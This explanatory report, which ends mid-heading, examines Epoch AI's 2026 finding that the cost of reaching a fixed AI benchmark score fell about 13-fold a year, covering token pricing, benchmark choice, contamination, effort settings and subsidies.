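# How Epoch AI measured the falling cost of a fixed level of AI performance

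## What the study set out to measure

The price of thought is Epoch AI's name for what a user pays for an AI model to reach a particular score on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks used to score models. In *The plunging price of thought*, a report Epoch published in September 2026, Roodman (2026) followed this price over three years and estimated that it had fallen about 47% per quarter, or 13-fold per year, since 2023. At that pace, a score that costs a dollar per question to reach would cost about eight cents per question a year later.

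Epoch AI is a research nonprofit that collects data on AI and tries to stay neutral about what people should do with it. According to Epoch AI's *Making sense of AI*, it began in 2021 as a group of volunteers who gathered information on hundreds of machine learning models, and became an organisation after their 2022 paper on the computing power used in training. It also runs its own tests of new models. That experience is useful for a study of this kind because calculating the cost of a benchmark score requires knowing how much text the model produced to get it.

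Stewart (2026) credits the work to David Roodman and Luke Emberson in Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*. Roodman spent most of his earlier career outside AI. According to his Coefficient Giving staff profile, *David Roodman*, he has a mathematics degree from Harvard and spent nine years at the Worldwatch Institute and eleven at the Center for Global Development. He then took a job looking for weak points in the research behind a grantmaker's decisions. His past subjects include the growth of the human economy over millennia.

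The report was out by 23 September, when Tabarrok (2026) reported its main figures in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, on the economics blog Marginal Revolution. Five days later, Roodman and Lynette Bye (2026) published *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, a summary for general readers with links to the data and code. The summary opens with a 13-fold annual fall "over the past five years", but the benchmark measurements cover only three years. For the earlier period, back to OpenAI's full release of GPT-3 in November 2021, Roodman and Bye rely on what they call coarser evidence.

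Roodman and Bye's main example comes from GPQA Diamond, a PhD-level multiple-choice exam in physics, chemistry and biology. They estimate that OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on it for an average of $0.30 per question. Just under 18 months later, another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, did as well for $0.0004 per question, which they give as a 725-fold fall. The example has a small error in either the first model's name or its date. They date o3 to 31 January 2025, but OpenAI released o3-mini, a smaller model, that day and o3 itself in April. If the name is right, the fall took about two and a half months less than they say.

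### Tokens, questions and scores

Inference means running a trained model to produce answers. Software developers who buy inference directly from an AI company usually pay by the token, a unit of text that is often a word or part of one. OpenAI's *Pricing* lists one rate for input tokens (the text a user sends) and a higher one for output tokens (the text the model writes). In September 2026, GPT-5.6 Luna cost $0.20 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens. GPT-6 Astra, the company's flagship, cost $10 and $50.

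The number of output tokens is hard to guess from the length of an answer, because many current models are reasoning models, which their developers have trained to write out intermediate steps before answering. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models*, users do not see these reasoning tokens but pay for them at the output rate, and a single response may use anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of them. A sample usage record in the guide shows 75 input tokens and 1,186 output tokens, of which 1,024 were reasoning tokens. At GPT-5.5's list price of $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, that exchange would cost about 3.6 cents, including 3.1 cents for the hidden reasoning.

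"The price of AI" can mean the price of a token, the cost of answering a question, or the cost of answering questions to a given standard. These may not rise and fall together. Suppose two models are on sale in spring and two more arrive in autumn. This example ignores input tokens, which add little to the cost when the questions are short.

| Invented model | On sale from | Price per million output tokens | Output tokens per question | Cost per question | Benchmark score |
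| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Spring | $2 | 20,000 | 4.0 cents | 76% |
| B | Spring | $10 | 1,500 | 1.5 cents | 60% |
| C | Autumn | $4 | 4,000 | 1.6 cents | 76% |
| D | Autumn | $10 | 12,000 | 12.0 cents | 90% |

Model B's tokens cost five times as much as model A's, but B costs less than half as much per question because it writes far fewer of them. However, B scores below 75%, so in spring someone who needs at least that score has to buy A, at 4 cents a question. In autumn that person can buy C for 1.6 cents a question, so the cost of reaching 75% has fallen by 60%, even though C charges twice as much per token as A. Meanwhile, a customer who always buys the highest-scoring model has moved from A to D and pays three times as much per question as before. Epoch measures the cost for the buyer who needs only 75%. This differs from the average price of AI products or tasks, as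 TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026) pointed out. Because Epoch measures price, the result falls when a company sells inference at a loss as well as when one finds a more efficient way to run its models.

Cases like A and B are common among real models. In *The Price Reversal Phenomenon*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran eight reasoning models on nine sets of tasks and compared the bills. In 55 of 252 pairings, or 21.8%, the model with the lower list price cost more. Google's Gemini 3 Flash had a list price 78% below that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, but cost 22% more over all the tasks. To find the cause, Chen and colleagues recalculated every bill as if reasoning tokens were free, and the number of reversals dropped by 70%. Their results show that token list prices are a poor guide to what people pay, but they compared cost per question without considering the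 models' scores, so the results don't show which model was the better buy.

Comparing prices over time raises the same problem. OpenAI still lists a 2023 version of GPT-4 at $60 per million output tokens, and GPT-6 Astra costs $50. That small drop over three years doesn't reflect everything Astra can do that GPT-4 could not. Fixing the score removes this problem and greatly changes the result. From o3-mini to GPT-5.6 Luna, the output price fell less than fourfold, from $4.40 to $1.20. If Roodman and Bye did mean o3, which cost $40 at launch before OpenAI cut its price, the fall was 33-fold. Neither drop is close to 725-fold. Most of the remaining gap must come from Luna using far fewer tokens. At its September list price, $0.0004 buys about 330 output tokens, perhaps 250 words, which leaves very little room for written-out reasoning.

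Epoch AI had already used a fixed-score measure in a March 2025 analysis, which tracked the price per token of models that matched the scores of earlier leading models on six benchmarks. The price of matching GPT-4 on PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold per year, and the rate across all the levels ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold per year. But a reasoning model can use ten times as many tokens to reach the same score, and the price per token doesn't reflect that added cost. The 2026 report uses cost per question, which includes the extra tokens.

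*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) shows how much the choice of definition matters by applying several definitions to the same public price data for 2025 and 2026. Zhu found that token prices fell by about 10% a year when following the same models from month to month, as statistical agencies do for software, and by about 52% a year after adjusting for the quality of the models on sale. The buyer's price per completed task stopped falling, because reasoning models increased token use faster than token prices fell. That price and one that falls 13-fold a year are different quantities, even if both are called the cost of AI.

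Epoch AI's researchers first chose five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. For each model, they calculated the cost per question, the average amount a user pays for one attempt at one question. They then set fixed scores as performance levels. For each level, they identified the cheapest model at each date that scored at least that well, which gave a series of lowest costs over time. Finally, they fitted a trend to these series to estimate how quickly costs fell.

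### Quarterly falls, annual falls and log points

The headline rate comes in two equivalent forms, a fall of 47% per quarter and a 13-fold fall per year. A price that falls by 47% each quarter keeps 53% of its value each time, so a price of one dollar drops to 53 cents after three months, 28 cents after six, 15 cents after nine and 7.9 cents after a year. The original dollar is a little under 13 times that final price.

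The four quarterly falls of 47% can't be added together, because each applies to a smaller price than the one before. If the price starts at $1, it falls by 47 cents in the first quarter and by only about 7 cents in the last. Adding the percentages would give a fall of 188%, which is impossible because a 100% fall already brings the price to zero.

Averaging percentages gives the wrong result for the same reason. If a price falls by 70% in one quarter and doesn't change in the next, the average fall is 35% a quarter. But two falls of 35% would leave 42% of the starting price, when only 30% is left. This matters for AI prices in particular, because the lowest price of reaching a given score often stays the same for months and then drops suddenly when a new model comes out.

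Economists get round this with logarithms, which turn repeated multiplication into addition, so price changes can be added and averaged. A log point here is a change of 1 in the natural logarithm of a price. A 47% fall leaves 0.53 of the original price, and the natural logarithm of 0.53 is about −0.635, so the price falls by 0.635 log points. Four such quarters make a fall of 2.54 log points a year. A halving is always a fall of 0.693 log points, so at this rate the price halves in 0.693 / 0.635 ≈ 1.09 quarters, or about 3.3 months.

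| Fall per quarter | Share of the price left after a year | Annual fall | Log points per year | Time to halve |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 24% | 4.2-fold | 1.43 | 5.8 months |
| 40% | 13% | 7.7-fold | 2.04 | 4.1 months |
| 47% | 7.9% | 12.7-fold | 2.54 | 3.3 months |
| 50% | 6.3% | 16-fold | 2.77 | 3.0 months |
| 60% | 2.6% | 39-fold | 3.67 | 2.3 months |

Percentages make fast declines look more alike than they are. In log points, a price that falls 60% a quarter is falling about 2.6 times as fast as one that falls 30%, rather than twice as fast. After a year, the first price is down 39-fold and the second only about fourfold. Compounding also magnifies small differences. A quarterly fall that rounds to 47% could be anywhere from 46.5% to 47.5%, which gives an annual fall of about 12-fold to 13-fold.

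Log points make it easier to compare results across studies. Zhu's quality-adjusted index fell by 0.73 log points a year, while Epoch's measure, the price of thought, fell by 2.54, about three and a half times as fast. The cost of a 75% score on GPQA Diamond fell faster still. It dropped 725-fold, or 6.59 log points, in 18 months. That is about 1.1 log points per quarter, equivalent to a fall of 67% per quarter or roughly 80-fold per year. At the headline rate of 47% per quarter, the cost would have dropped only about 45-fold in the same time. Roodman and Bye opened with a steep case, and the 47% is an average over rates that vary with the benchmark and with how long ago a model first reached the score.

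## Choosing the benchmarks

In their summary, Roodman and Bye name only two of Epoch AI's five benchmarks, GPQA Diamond and chess. TechSpot adds FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. The other two are less certain, but Roodman and Bye give separate ranges of rates for "game-based puzzles" and "math problems", which suggests that the study used two tests of each kind alongside GPQA Diamond.

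The second game is probably Mystery Game Puzzles, because it and Chess Puzzles are the only sets of game puzzles that Epoch AI runs itself, according to the list of benchmarks used in its capabilities index, a combined score for comparing models. The second mathematics test is less certain. It could be OTIS Mock AIME or MATH Level 5, two sets of competition problems that Epoch also runs, or both mathematics tests could come from FrontierMath, because Epoch scores FrontierMath's Tiers 1–3 and its harder Tier 4 separately.

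This choice would affect the result. Roodman and Bye found that costs fall fastest soon after a model first reaches a score. Models from 2023 and 2024 could solve some competition problems but almost nothing in FrontierMath, so a competition test would add scores first reached earlier, whose costs fall more slowly, to the average. A second FrontierMath tier would add mostly recent scores, whose costs tend to fall faster.

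| Benchmark | Part of the study? | Questions | Form of answer | Score from guessing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPQA Diamond | Yes | 198 | One of four options | 25% |
| FrontierMath | Yes | Originally 300 in Tiers 1–3 and 50 in Tier 4 | A number or other mathematical object | Close to 0% |
| Chess Puzzles | Yes | 100 | One move | About 3% |
| Mystery Game Puzzles | Probably | 100 | One move | Unknown, because the game is secret |
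| OTIS Mock AIME | Possibly | 15 per exam | A whole number from 0 to 999 | 0.1% |

### What the questions look like

*GPQA*, a guide to running the test with the open-source Inspect software, includes a sample question about two quantum states that last 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ seconds. The question asks which of four energy differences would be large enough to tell them apart. The shorter a state lasts, the less precise its energy is. For the first state, the uncertainty is several ten-millionths of an electronvolt, and only one of the four options, 10⁻⁴ electronvolts, is larger than that. The answer takes one line of arithmetic for someone who knows the uncertainty principle, but other people will struggle to look it up. According to Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, experts with PhDs score 65% on these questions, and skilled people from other fields score 34% even with web access.

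Each GPQA Diamond question has four options, so random guessing should score about 25%. Some early models scored lower, which can happen when a model often fails to give its answer in the required form. Yi-34B-Chat, for example, averaged 15% over 16 runs by Epoch AI. For its capabilities index, Epoch rescales scores so that guessing counts as zero, which turns 75% on GPQA Diamond into 67%. The same rescaling turns 81.25%, the threshold that TechSpot gives for the study's main measure, into exactly 75%, so Epoch may have set the threshold on the rescaled scores.

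Mathematicians wrote the FrontierMath problems specially for the benchmark. They range from undergraduate level to research level, and each has an answer that a computer can check. Epoch has since revised the set, after finding errors in 43% of the Tier 1–3 problems and 40% of those in Tier 4. Neither Roodman and Bye nor TechSpot says whether the price study used version 1 or version 2.

If a model can't get credit for a faulty problem, the highest possible score on Tiers 1–3 of version 1 is 57%. A model that scored 30% had solved just over half of the problems it could get credit for. Epoch corrects for this in its capabilities index. Without a correction, combining version 1 and version 2 scores would create a false drop in cost, because a given score is easier to reach on version 2. TechSpot reports that FrontierMath costs changed little between 2025 and 2026 and then dropped sharply in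 mid-2026. New models may well explain that drop, but a change of version could also produce one.

Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) describes how a computer program generated the chess positions. The program started each game with six random moves per side, then let the chess engine Stockfish continue at a randomly chosen skill level. Stockfish at full strength then looked for positions with a single best move that the weaker version had missed. The program threw out positions where the best move was an obvious capture. A model receives the position as a line of text and gets credit only if it finds the best move. Chess positions often have about 30 legal moves, so a random move would be right about 3% of the time.

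These puzzles are hard for people too. Epoch gave five players 20 puzzles each, and the best two, rated 2400 and 2035, scored 75%. A player rated 2265 scored 50%. When Epoch published the benchmark in December 2025, no frontier model had reached 40%.

Mystery Game Puzzles uses the same design, with positions from a variant of a well-known game. Epoch AI's *Mystery Game Puzzles* (2026) leaves out the name of the game, the prompt and any sample positions, to make it harder for developers to prepare their models for the test. OTIS Mock AIME is more conventional. It comes from a mathematics olympiad training programme whose mock exams imitate the American Invitational Mathematics Examination.

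### What the method needs from a benchmark

Roodman and Bye don't explain why Epoch chose these five benchmarks, but the method rules out many alternatives. Tracking a price from 2023 to 2026 requires scores for models from the whole period and a record of how many tokens each model used, which published scores often lack. Both requirements favour tests that Epoch runs itself. Its capabilities index draws on 59 benchmarks, but Epoch runs only 13 of them, counting both versions of FrontierMath. For the rest, it relies on outside leaderboards and scores reported by the companies that make the models.

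A new benchmark can meet these needs if older models are still available to test. Chess Puzzles came out more than two years after the study's starting point, and Mystery Game Puzzles came out about two months before the report. Either Epoch later tested older models on them, or those price series start late.

*The Price of Progress* (2025), an earlier study of the cost of reaching a fixed score, used a similar set of benchmarks. It took scores for GPQA Diamond, OTIS Mock AIME and a software engineering test from Epoch's public database, and matched them to old price lists from the Internet Archive.

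Test conditions also need to stay the same, or a change of settings can look like a change in price. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* tested OpenAI's gpt-oss on GPQA Diamond with different prompts and settings, and the model's average score ranged from 74% to 80%. With only 198 questions, that spread could have been due to chance, and repeated runs with the same setup varied about as much.

Random variation between runs matters when a study looks for the cheapest model above a fixed score. A cheap model that would average 74% over many runs will sometimes get 76%, and it may then set the price of a 75% score. This makes costs look lower than they are. Much of the error cancels out in the trend because it affects both early and late prices. But the error probably grows as more cheap models come on the market, since each one is another chance for a lucky run.

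The conditions did vary in Chess Puzzles. Epoch released version 2 on 14 October 2026, after the price study came out, so the study must have used version 1. That month Generality Labs, an organisation that audits benchmarks, gave Chess Puzzles a "Verified" verdict but found that token budgets varied within a single recorded version and that several Claude configurations often used up their budget without giving an answer. A model that does this costs a lot to run and scores nothing. With a bigger budget it might score higher at an even greater cost, so the budget affects both numbers that Epoch needs. In version 2, every model gets a million output tokens per puzzle and must answer immediately if it runs out.

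Finally, on a useful benchmark, early models score high enough for researchers to record an early price but low enough to leave room for later models to improve. GPQA Diamond left such room in 2023 but leaves little now. GPT-6 Astra scores 96.3% in Artificial Analysis' tests, and Epoch AI's *RIP classic benchmarks* describes GPQA as saturated, meaning that the best models score too close to the maximum for the test to separate them. Researchers therefore can't add higher performance levels, but they can still track the cost of a 75% score for as long as cheaper models keep reaching it.

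### What the five leave out

*RIP classic benchmarks* also describes most older tests as sets of short, text-only questions with easily graded answers, on which human experts could beat the models. GPQA Diamond and the puzzle sets fit this description closely, which makes them cheap to run on dozens of models. It also means they leave out long tasks, images and anything without a clear right answer.

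Long coding jobs are the clearest case. In July 2026, Stewart described a test in which Epoch let models work alone for weeks at a time to rebuild real programs from scratch, some with tens of thousands of lines of code. The best model scored 56%. Repeating such a test on every cheap model since 2023 would be expensive, and most of the early ones would make little or no progress. The prompt can also make a large difference on these jobs, although it usually matters little for reasoning models on a test like GPQA Diamond.

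Epoch could have used a more practical benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, which tests fixing problems in real software and which Epoch runs itself. Writing would have been harder to include, because the only writing test in Epoch's capabilities index comes from an outside leaderboard and the quality of writing depends on a judge's opinion.

Leaving out code doesn't necessarily make the fall in cost look faster. *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve* tracked the cost of reaching fixed scores on two coding benchmarks and found that it halved about every two months, compared with 3.3 months at Epoch's headline rate. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 cost about $0.60 per task on one of them, WeirdML, a set of 19 unusual machine learning tasks. Llama 3.3 70B later matched its score for about $0.0014 per task. But both benchmarks use short, automatically graded tasks, so they don't show how quickly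 the cost of a week of programming has fallen.

### Familiar questions

Newer models have an advantage on any test that came out before their training. Their training text may contain the questions and answers, which researchers call contamination. Their developers may also have trained them on similar questions, which can raise their test scores more than it improves their other work. Both would exaggerate the fall in cost, because a cheap new model could match an expensive old one on the test but not on other tasks.

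Familiarity with a benchmark's questions can also lower costs, because a model that has memorized an answer doesn't need to use tokens working it out. GPT-5.6 Luna's cost on GPQA Diamond covers only about 330 output tokens per question. That could be because the model has memorized answers, or because it has become better at science and needs fewer steps.

The risk that a model has trained on the test questions, or on similar ones, varies by test. GPQA's questions have been public since 2023. Epoch keeps most FrontierMath problems private, but OpenAI, which paid for the original set, has access to many of them. Epoch generated new chess positions, but a developer could use a chess engine to make thousands of similar puzzles and train a model on those. Keeping the mystery game secret makes this kind of training much harder.

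If familiarity explained most of the fall, costs should have dropped faster on public tests than on protected ones. The evidence is mixed. Costs fell more slowly on games than on mathematics, but the mathematics tests include FrontierMath, whose problems are mostly private.

As a rough calculation, suppose familiarity with a benchmark lets a cheap model reach a score one quarter earlier than it otherwise would. At the headline rate, the latest price would then look 47% too low. Over three years, correcting that error would reduce the quarterly fall from 47% to 44%, and the annual fall from 13-fold to about 10-fold. Over 18 months, the corrected fall would be 41% a quarter, or about 8-fold a year. The price would still be falling very fast, but the error matters more for scores that models have reached only recently. Zhu found that dropping benchmarks with signs of contamination also moved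 another price index substantially, even though it barely changed the ranking of models.

Roodman and Bye respond to doubts about benchmarks only in general terms. They call benchmarks "an imperfect proxy" for what AI costs in the market and consider their numbers "reasonably representative of reality" but not exact. They don't estimate how much contamination or tuning contributes to the fall in cost. In October 2026, Stewart announced Benchmark Reviews, an Epoch initiative to audit the quality of AI tests. Audits can find bad questions and grading errors, but the published findings on Chess Puzzles don't cover whether developers had trained their models on similar positions.

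### From a test score to finished work

A reader named Mira raised a different problem in a comment on Roodman and Bye's summary. Real work also involves retries, software that checks the results, and a person who approves them before use. Mira expected the cost of all this to fall much more slowly than 13-fold a year, and suggested measuring the cost per completed task that someone can check.

Retries alone wouldn't slow the fall in cost. If a model gets 75% of tasks right and its failures are easy to spot, a user needs 1.33 attempts on average for each correct result. At 30 cents an attempt, a correct result costs 40 cents on average. A cheaper model with the same success rate needs the same number of attempts, so the cost of a correct result falls as quickly as the cost per question.

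Human review is a stronger objection, because people's time doesn't get cheaper when inference does. Suppose a task takes $1 of inference and $5 of checking. A 13-fold fall in the cost of inference would reduce the total from $6 to about $5.08, or by 15%. Roodman and Bye concede the general point in their caveat about market costs, but their 13-fold figure covers only inference.

Two models with similar test scores may also need different amounts of checking. If cheap models make more mistakes in real work than their test scores suggest, someone who switches to the cheapest model with a 75% score could lose part of the saving to extra checking, which Epoch's cost per question wouldn't include. Epoch has begun to look at real work separately. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 report, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, in which researchers tried six models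 on Epoch's own work.

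## Working out what a model costs per question

Putting a price on a benchmark score takes two kinds of data: how many tokens the model read and wrote during the test, and what the seller charged for them. Hazy Research's *Cost Tracking*, the documentation for a Stanford group's measuring software, gives the usual formula for one question. Multiply the input tokens by the input price, multiply the output tokens by the output price, and add the results. For a whole benchmark, a researcher totals the tokens over all the questions and divides the bill by the number of questions:

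cost per question = (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price) ÷ number of questions

Suppose a model takes a test of 200 questions, and its maker charges $0.50 per million input tokens and $4 per million output tokens. The numbers here are invented.

| Type of text | Tokens over the whole test | Price per million tokens | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions and instructions (input) | 60,000 | $0.50 | $0.03 |
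| Visible answers (output) | 40,000 | $4.00 | $0.16 |
| Hidden reasoning (output) | 1,160,000 | $4.00 | $4.64 |
| Total | 1,260,000 | | $4.83 |

The test costs $4.83 to run, or about 2.4 cents per question, and 96% of that pays for reasoning that the user never sees. Counting only the visible text would give about 0.1 cents per question, 1/25 of the actual cost.

A few long attempts can push the average up. If the 20 hardest questions took 30,000 output tokens each, they would account for half of all the output, and the other 180 would cost only about 1.3 cents each. The average also includes wrong answers, because users pay for those too. A researcher who runs the test several times has to divide the total cost by the total number of attempts.

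### Where the tokens and prices come from

Roodman and Bye leave most of the decisions about tokens and prices out of their summary. Some of those decisions matter much more than others, because an error changes the measured rate of decline only if it grows or shrinks over time as a percentage of the true cost. If Epoch overstated all its costs by half, a fall from $1 to 8 cents would look like a fall from $1.50 to 12 cents, which is the same 12.5-fold drop.

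The best source of token counts is a researcher's own test runs, because sellers report token use with each response. Epoch may have these records for the benchmarks it runs itself. Where a count is missing, researchers can repeat the test if the model is still on sale, estimate the count from a similar model, or leave the model out. Chen and colleagues found that reasoning models differ widely in how many tokens they use, so estimates are risky. Leaving out a cheap model makes the lowest cost look too high until another cheap model is released. If most of the gaps are among older models, early costs will look too high and the fall will look too steep.

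The date of each price can make a bigger difference, as with GPT-5.6 Luna. Roytburg (2026) reports in *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom* that OpenAI had cut Luna's price by 80% since its launch, according to its finance chief, Sarah Friar. If the cut was the same for input and output tokens, Luna launched at $1 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens, five times its September prices. Luna's output tokens would then have cost more at launch than o3-mini's did in early 2025.

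Roodman and Bye date Luna's cost of $0.0004 per question to the model's release, but the amount fits the September price better. If a GPQA Diamond question and its instructions take 250 input tokens, $0.0004 would leave enough for only 25 output tokens at the launch price, little more than the letter of the answer. At the September price, there would be enough for about 290.

If Epoch did use the September price, a question cost about $0.002 on the day Luna came out. The cost of a 75% score would then have fallen about 145-fold by Luna's release, and the later price cut would have reduced it by another factor of five. For this example, the quarterly fall would be 56% instead of 67%.

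The same arithmetic helps settle whether the first model in the comparison was o3 or o3-mini. At o3's launch price of $40 per million output tokens, 30 cents buys about 7,500 tokens, a normal amount for a reasoning model. At o3-mini's $4.40, it buys about 68,000, which is a lot for a multiple-choice question. The model was therefore probably o3, and the mistake is probably in the date.

Zhu dated prices by collecting them from archived web pages and recording when the archive captured each page. That produced 21,024 dated prices for 3,208 models from 86 providers, so a price cut appears in the data close to when it happened.

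Launch offers also complicate the calculation. The software developer Simon Willison noted that the Chinese company MiniMax gave away access to its M2 model until 7 November, then charged $0.30 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens. A free model would bring the lowest cost of reaching its score to zero, which has no logarithm, so a researcher fitting a trend to log prices has to ignore the offer or wait for the normal price.

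Open-weight models, which their developers publish for others to download and run, often have many sellers. *Observations about LLM inference pricing* found in public price data that the most expensive seller of a model often charges ten times as much as the cheapest. At Epoch's headline rate, prices take about 11 months to fall tenfold, so switching between sellers partway through a series could falsely add or hide almost a year of progress.

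A simple solution is to always use the cheapest seller's price. *How fast is algorithmic progress in AI inference* did this to try to avoid sellers that optimize for fast responses. However, a very cheap seller may run a compressed version of the model that scores lower than the version in the benchmark results.

Many companies also charge less for requests that can wait (batch processing) and for text the model has recently processed (caching). If Epoch left out a 50% batch discount that began partway through the three years, then with the discount included, the quarterly fall in cost would be about 50% instead of 47%.

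Caching makes little difference when a model reads one short question and answers it. It matters more when a model works in steps, because the user's software sends the earlier text back at each step. Willison quotes MiniMax's head of engineering, who explained that M2 needs its earlier reasoning passed back. If a model writes 1,000 tokens in each of ten steps, it produces 10,000 tokens of output but reads 45,000 tokens of its own earlier text.

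Adjusting for inflation makes little difference when a price falls this fast. If prices in general rose by 3% a year, the adjustment would turn a 12.7-fold annual fall into a 13.1-fold one.

### One model at several prices

Many reasoning models have an effort setting, often with levels such as low, medium and high, which controls how much reasoning they write before answering. More effort uses more tokens and usually gives a better score, so one model can have several costs per question. Ben Cottier of Epoch AI described this pattern in a talk, *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, in which he said that reasoning models become more accurate on many tasks the longer they work on a problem.

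However, extra spending doesn't let a model reach every score. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* points out that models couldn't do some tasks, however much they reasoned, until developers gave them more reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards successful attempts. That training also teaches models to make better use of long outputs, so a newer model may improve steadily with more effort where an older one would have stopped improving.

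*当“思考”开始像电一样便宜* (2026), a commentary published on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), explains how Epoch handled this. Epoch drew a curve for each model showing how its score and cost rise with a larger reasoning budget. It then overlaid the curves of many models to find the lowest cost of each score. On this account, each effort setting counts as a separate option, so one model could be the cheapest way to reach both 60% at low effort and 80% at high effort.

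This gives a fairer picture of what buyers can do than testing every model at maximum effort. Someone who needs only 75% on GPQA Diamond has no reason to pay for thousands of reasoning tokens if a few hundred will do. Luna's $0.0004 buys so few tokens that it probably comes from a low-effort setting or one with no reasoning.

Using a curve also means choosing how to estimate the cost of scores that fall between tested settings. Suppose a model costs 0.4 cents per question and scores 68% at low effort, and costs 2 cents and scores 80% at high effort. No tested setting scores exactly 75%. A researcher who uses only tested settings would put the cost of a 75% score at 2 cents. Drawing a straight line between the two results gives 1.33 cents, and drawing it on a logarithmic cost scale gives 1.02 cents.

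A buyer could get the 1.33-cent price by sending a random 58% of questions to the high setting and the rest to the low one, which would give an average score of 75%. The 1.02-cent price is available only if the model has a setting in between that performs as well as the line suggests. Roodman and Bye don't say whether Epoch estimated costs between settings.

The choice matters more when a model has few settings, spaced far apart. Filling in the gaps also smooths the data, because a small improvement in a model then slightly lowers the cost of reaching a given score, instead of having no effect until one of its settings passes the threshold.

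### What a price includes

A list price is the cost of the computing plus the seller's profit margin, or minus a subsidy if the seller charges less than it spends. Tabarrok takes Epoch's result to mean that models are "rapidly becoming cheaper to run". They probably are, but outsiders see only the price, so they can't tell by how much. *The Price of Progress* attributes falling prices to economic forces as well as to better hardware and algorithms.

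A model's price can fall much more than the cost of running it. OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80% within a few months of releasing the model. It may have found cheaper ways to run Luna in that time, but a fivefold improvement seems unlikely, so much of the cut probably came out of its margin. Roodman and Bye think companies may be able to charge extra for a new level of performance until competitors catch up, in which case part of the early fall in price is a fall in profit.

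The economist Nils Lehr took this further in a comment on their summary. He wrote that investors let AI companies run large losses while they build the technology, so prices fall partly because "firms subsidize users". He suggested adding the companies' losses, or at least their operating losses, to the AI figures, and expected this to make the curve much flatter.

Lehr is right that a subsidy would lower the cost Epoch measures, but a constant subsidy, like a constant error, wouldn't change the rate of decline. Subsidies would make the fall look faster than it is only if sellers reduced their prices relative to their costs over the period.

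At Epoch's headline rate of 13-fold a year, a price falls about 2,000-fold in three years. If sellers had charged twice their computing costs in 2023 and only half of them in 2026, costs would have fallen about 500-fold, or 8-fold a year. That is substantially slower, but still very fast.

If computing costs had fallen much more slowly, the subsidy would have to be far larger. With only a threefold fall each year, a company that broke even in 2023 would now have to charge a little over 1% of what it spends. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the annualised revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI in the tens of billions of dollars. A company with $20 billion in revenue that sold everything at that loss would be spending about $1.5 trillion a year on computing.

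A company couldn't do that across its whole business, but it could heavily subsidise a single model. Epoch's method would select such a model, because it uses the lowest cost of reaching each score. The subsidy could therefore affect Epoch's result much more than it affects the average price that customers pay.

Adding company losses to the price, as Lehr suggests, would be difficult because those losses also include the cost of developing future models. Suppose a company earns $10 billion a year from inference, spends $6 billion on the computing its customers use, and spends $8 billion on research and training. It loses $4 billion even though it makes a 40% margin on inference. Adding the whole loss to its prices would raise them by 40%, although the company isn't subsidising its users' computing.

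Even the cost of inference depends on which expenses one counts. According to *The finances of AI*, a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion to build and equip and $0.9 billion a year to operate. Spread evenly over five years, the $38 billion comes to $7.6 billion a year. A company could therefore charge several times its operating costs and still not earn back what it spent to build and equip the data centre.

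The evidence suggests that sellers of the leading models usually charge more than they spend on computing. *Observations about LLM inference pricing* estimates that many proprietary models sell at a substantial mark-up. Its author finds this unsurprising because the developers have development costs to recover and few competitors selling the same model. Hadley Wickham, who develops software for data scientists, looked at Kimi K3 in *How much do tokens really cost?* (2026). Kimi K3 is an open-weight model that many companies sell and that comes close to the best proprietary models. Wickham concluded that the suspicion that prices are heavily subsidized is mostly wrong.

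Open-weight models are a useful check because the companies that host them compete to sell the same product and don't have to recover the cost of training. If they can make money at a certain price, the developer of a similar proprietary model can probably cover its computing costs at that price too. However, the proprietary model may be larger, and the hosting companies may be losing money. Roytburg describes a price war among Chinese AI companies that is pushing token prices down.

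Margins on the leading models also seem to be shrinking. Roytburg cites data from Ramp, a company that manages business spending, showing that American businesses paid an average of 68 cents per million tokens in September 2026, down 41% from a peak in March. The average fell partly because customers switched to smaller models, so it doesn't measure the price of a fixed level of performance. OpenAI's average price had fallen to 48 cents, while Anthropic's was still 90 cents. Ara Kharazian, Ramp's chief economist, thinks that Anthropic can probably still charge more than its rivals, but that this advantage is "wearing down".

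Subsidies don't make Epoch's figure wrong about what buyers pay. They matter more for predicting future prices, because a company that sells at a loss may have to raise its prices later. Open-weight models limit how far prices could rise, since other companies can keep selling them for little more than the cost of computing.

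## Setting performance levels and finding the cheapest model for each

Once every model has a score and a cost per question, Epoch chooses which scores to track as performance levels. This choice greatly affects the price, because the last few points on a test can cost more than all the others. On *Razavi-Bench* (2026), a test of reasoning about analog circuits, a score of about 88% costs under $3 for 150 answers, or 2 cents each. A score of about 95% costs around $8, or 5 cents an answer. The last 3.5 points to the top score cost another $20, which brings the price to about 19 cents an answer.

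Roodman and Bye don't say how many levels Epoch used on each benchmark or how it chose them. Epoch must have used several, because they report how fast costs fall both just after models first reach a level and two years later. The second rate can only be measured at levels that models had already reached by about mid-2024.

Epoch AI's 2025 analysis set performance levels at the scores of well-known models rather than at even intervals, such as every five or ten points. A level set at GPT-4's score is easy to explain, but GPT-4 reaches it by definition. If GPT-4 scored unusually high by chance, later models have to match that inflated score, and costs appear to fall more slowly than they did.

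The mix of levels affects the average rate too. According to Roodman and Bye, costs fall by 66% per quarter when a level is new and by 32% two years later, so a study with many recent levels will find a faster average fall. Very high levels often have too little data to be useful, since a price trend can't be measured if only one model has reached a score. In *How fast is algorithmic progress in AI inference*, the GPQA Diamond group for scores above 70% contained only two data points.

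Adding more levels doesn't solve this problem. Every model that reaches 76% also reaches 74%, and few models score between the two, so the results at both levels come from mostly the same data.

### Correcting for guessing

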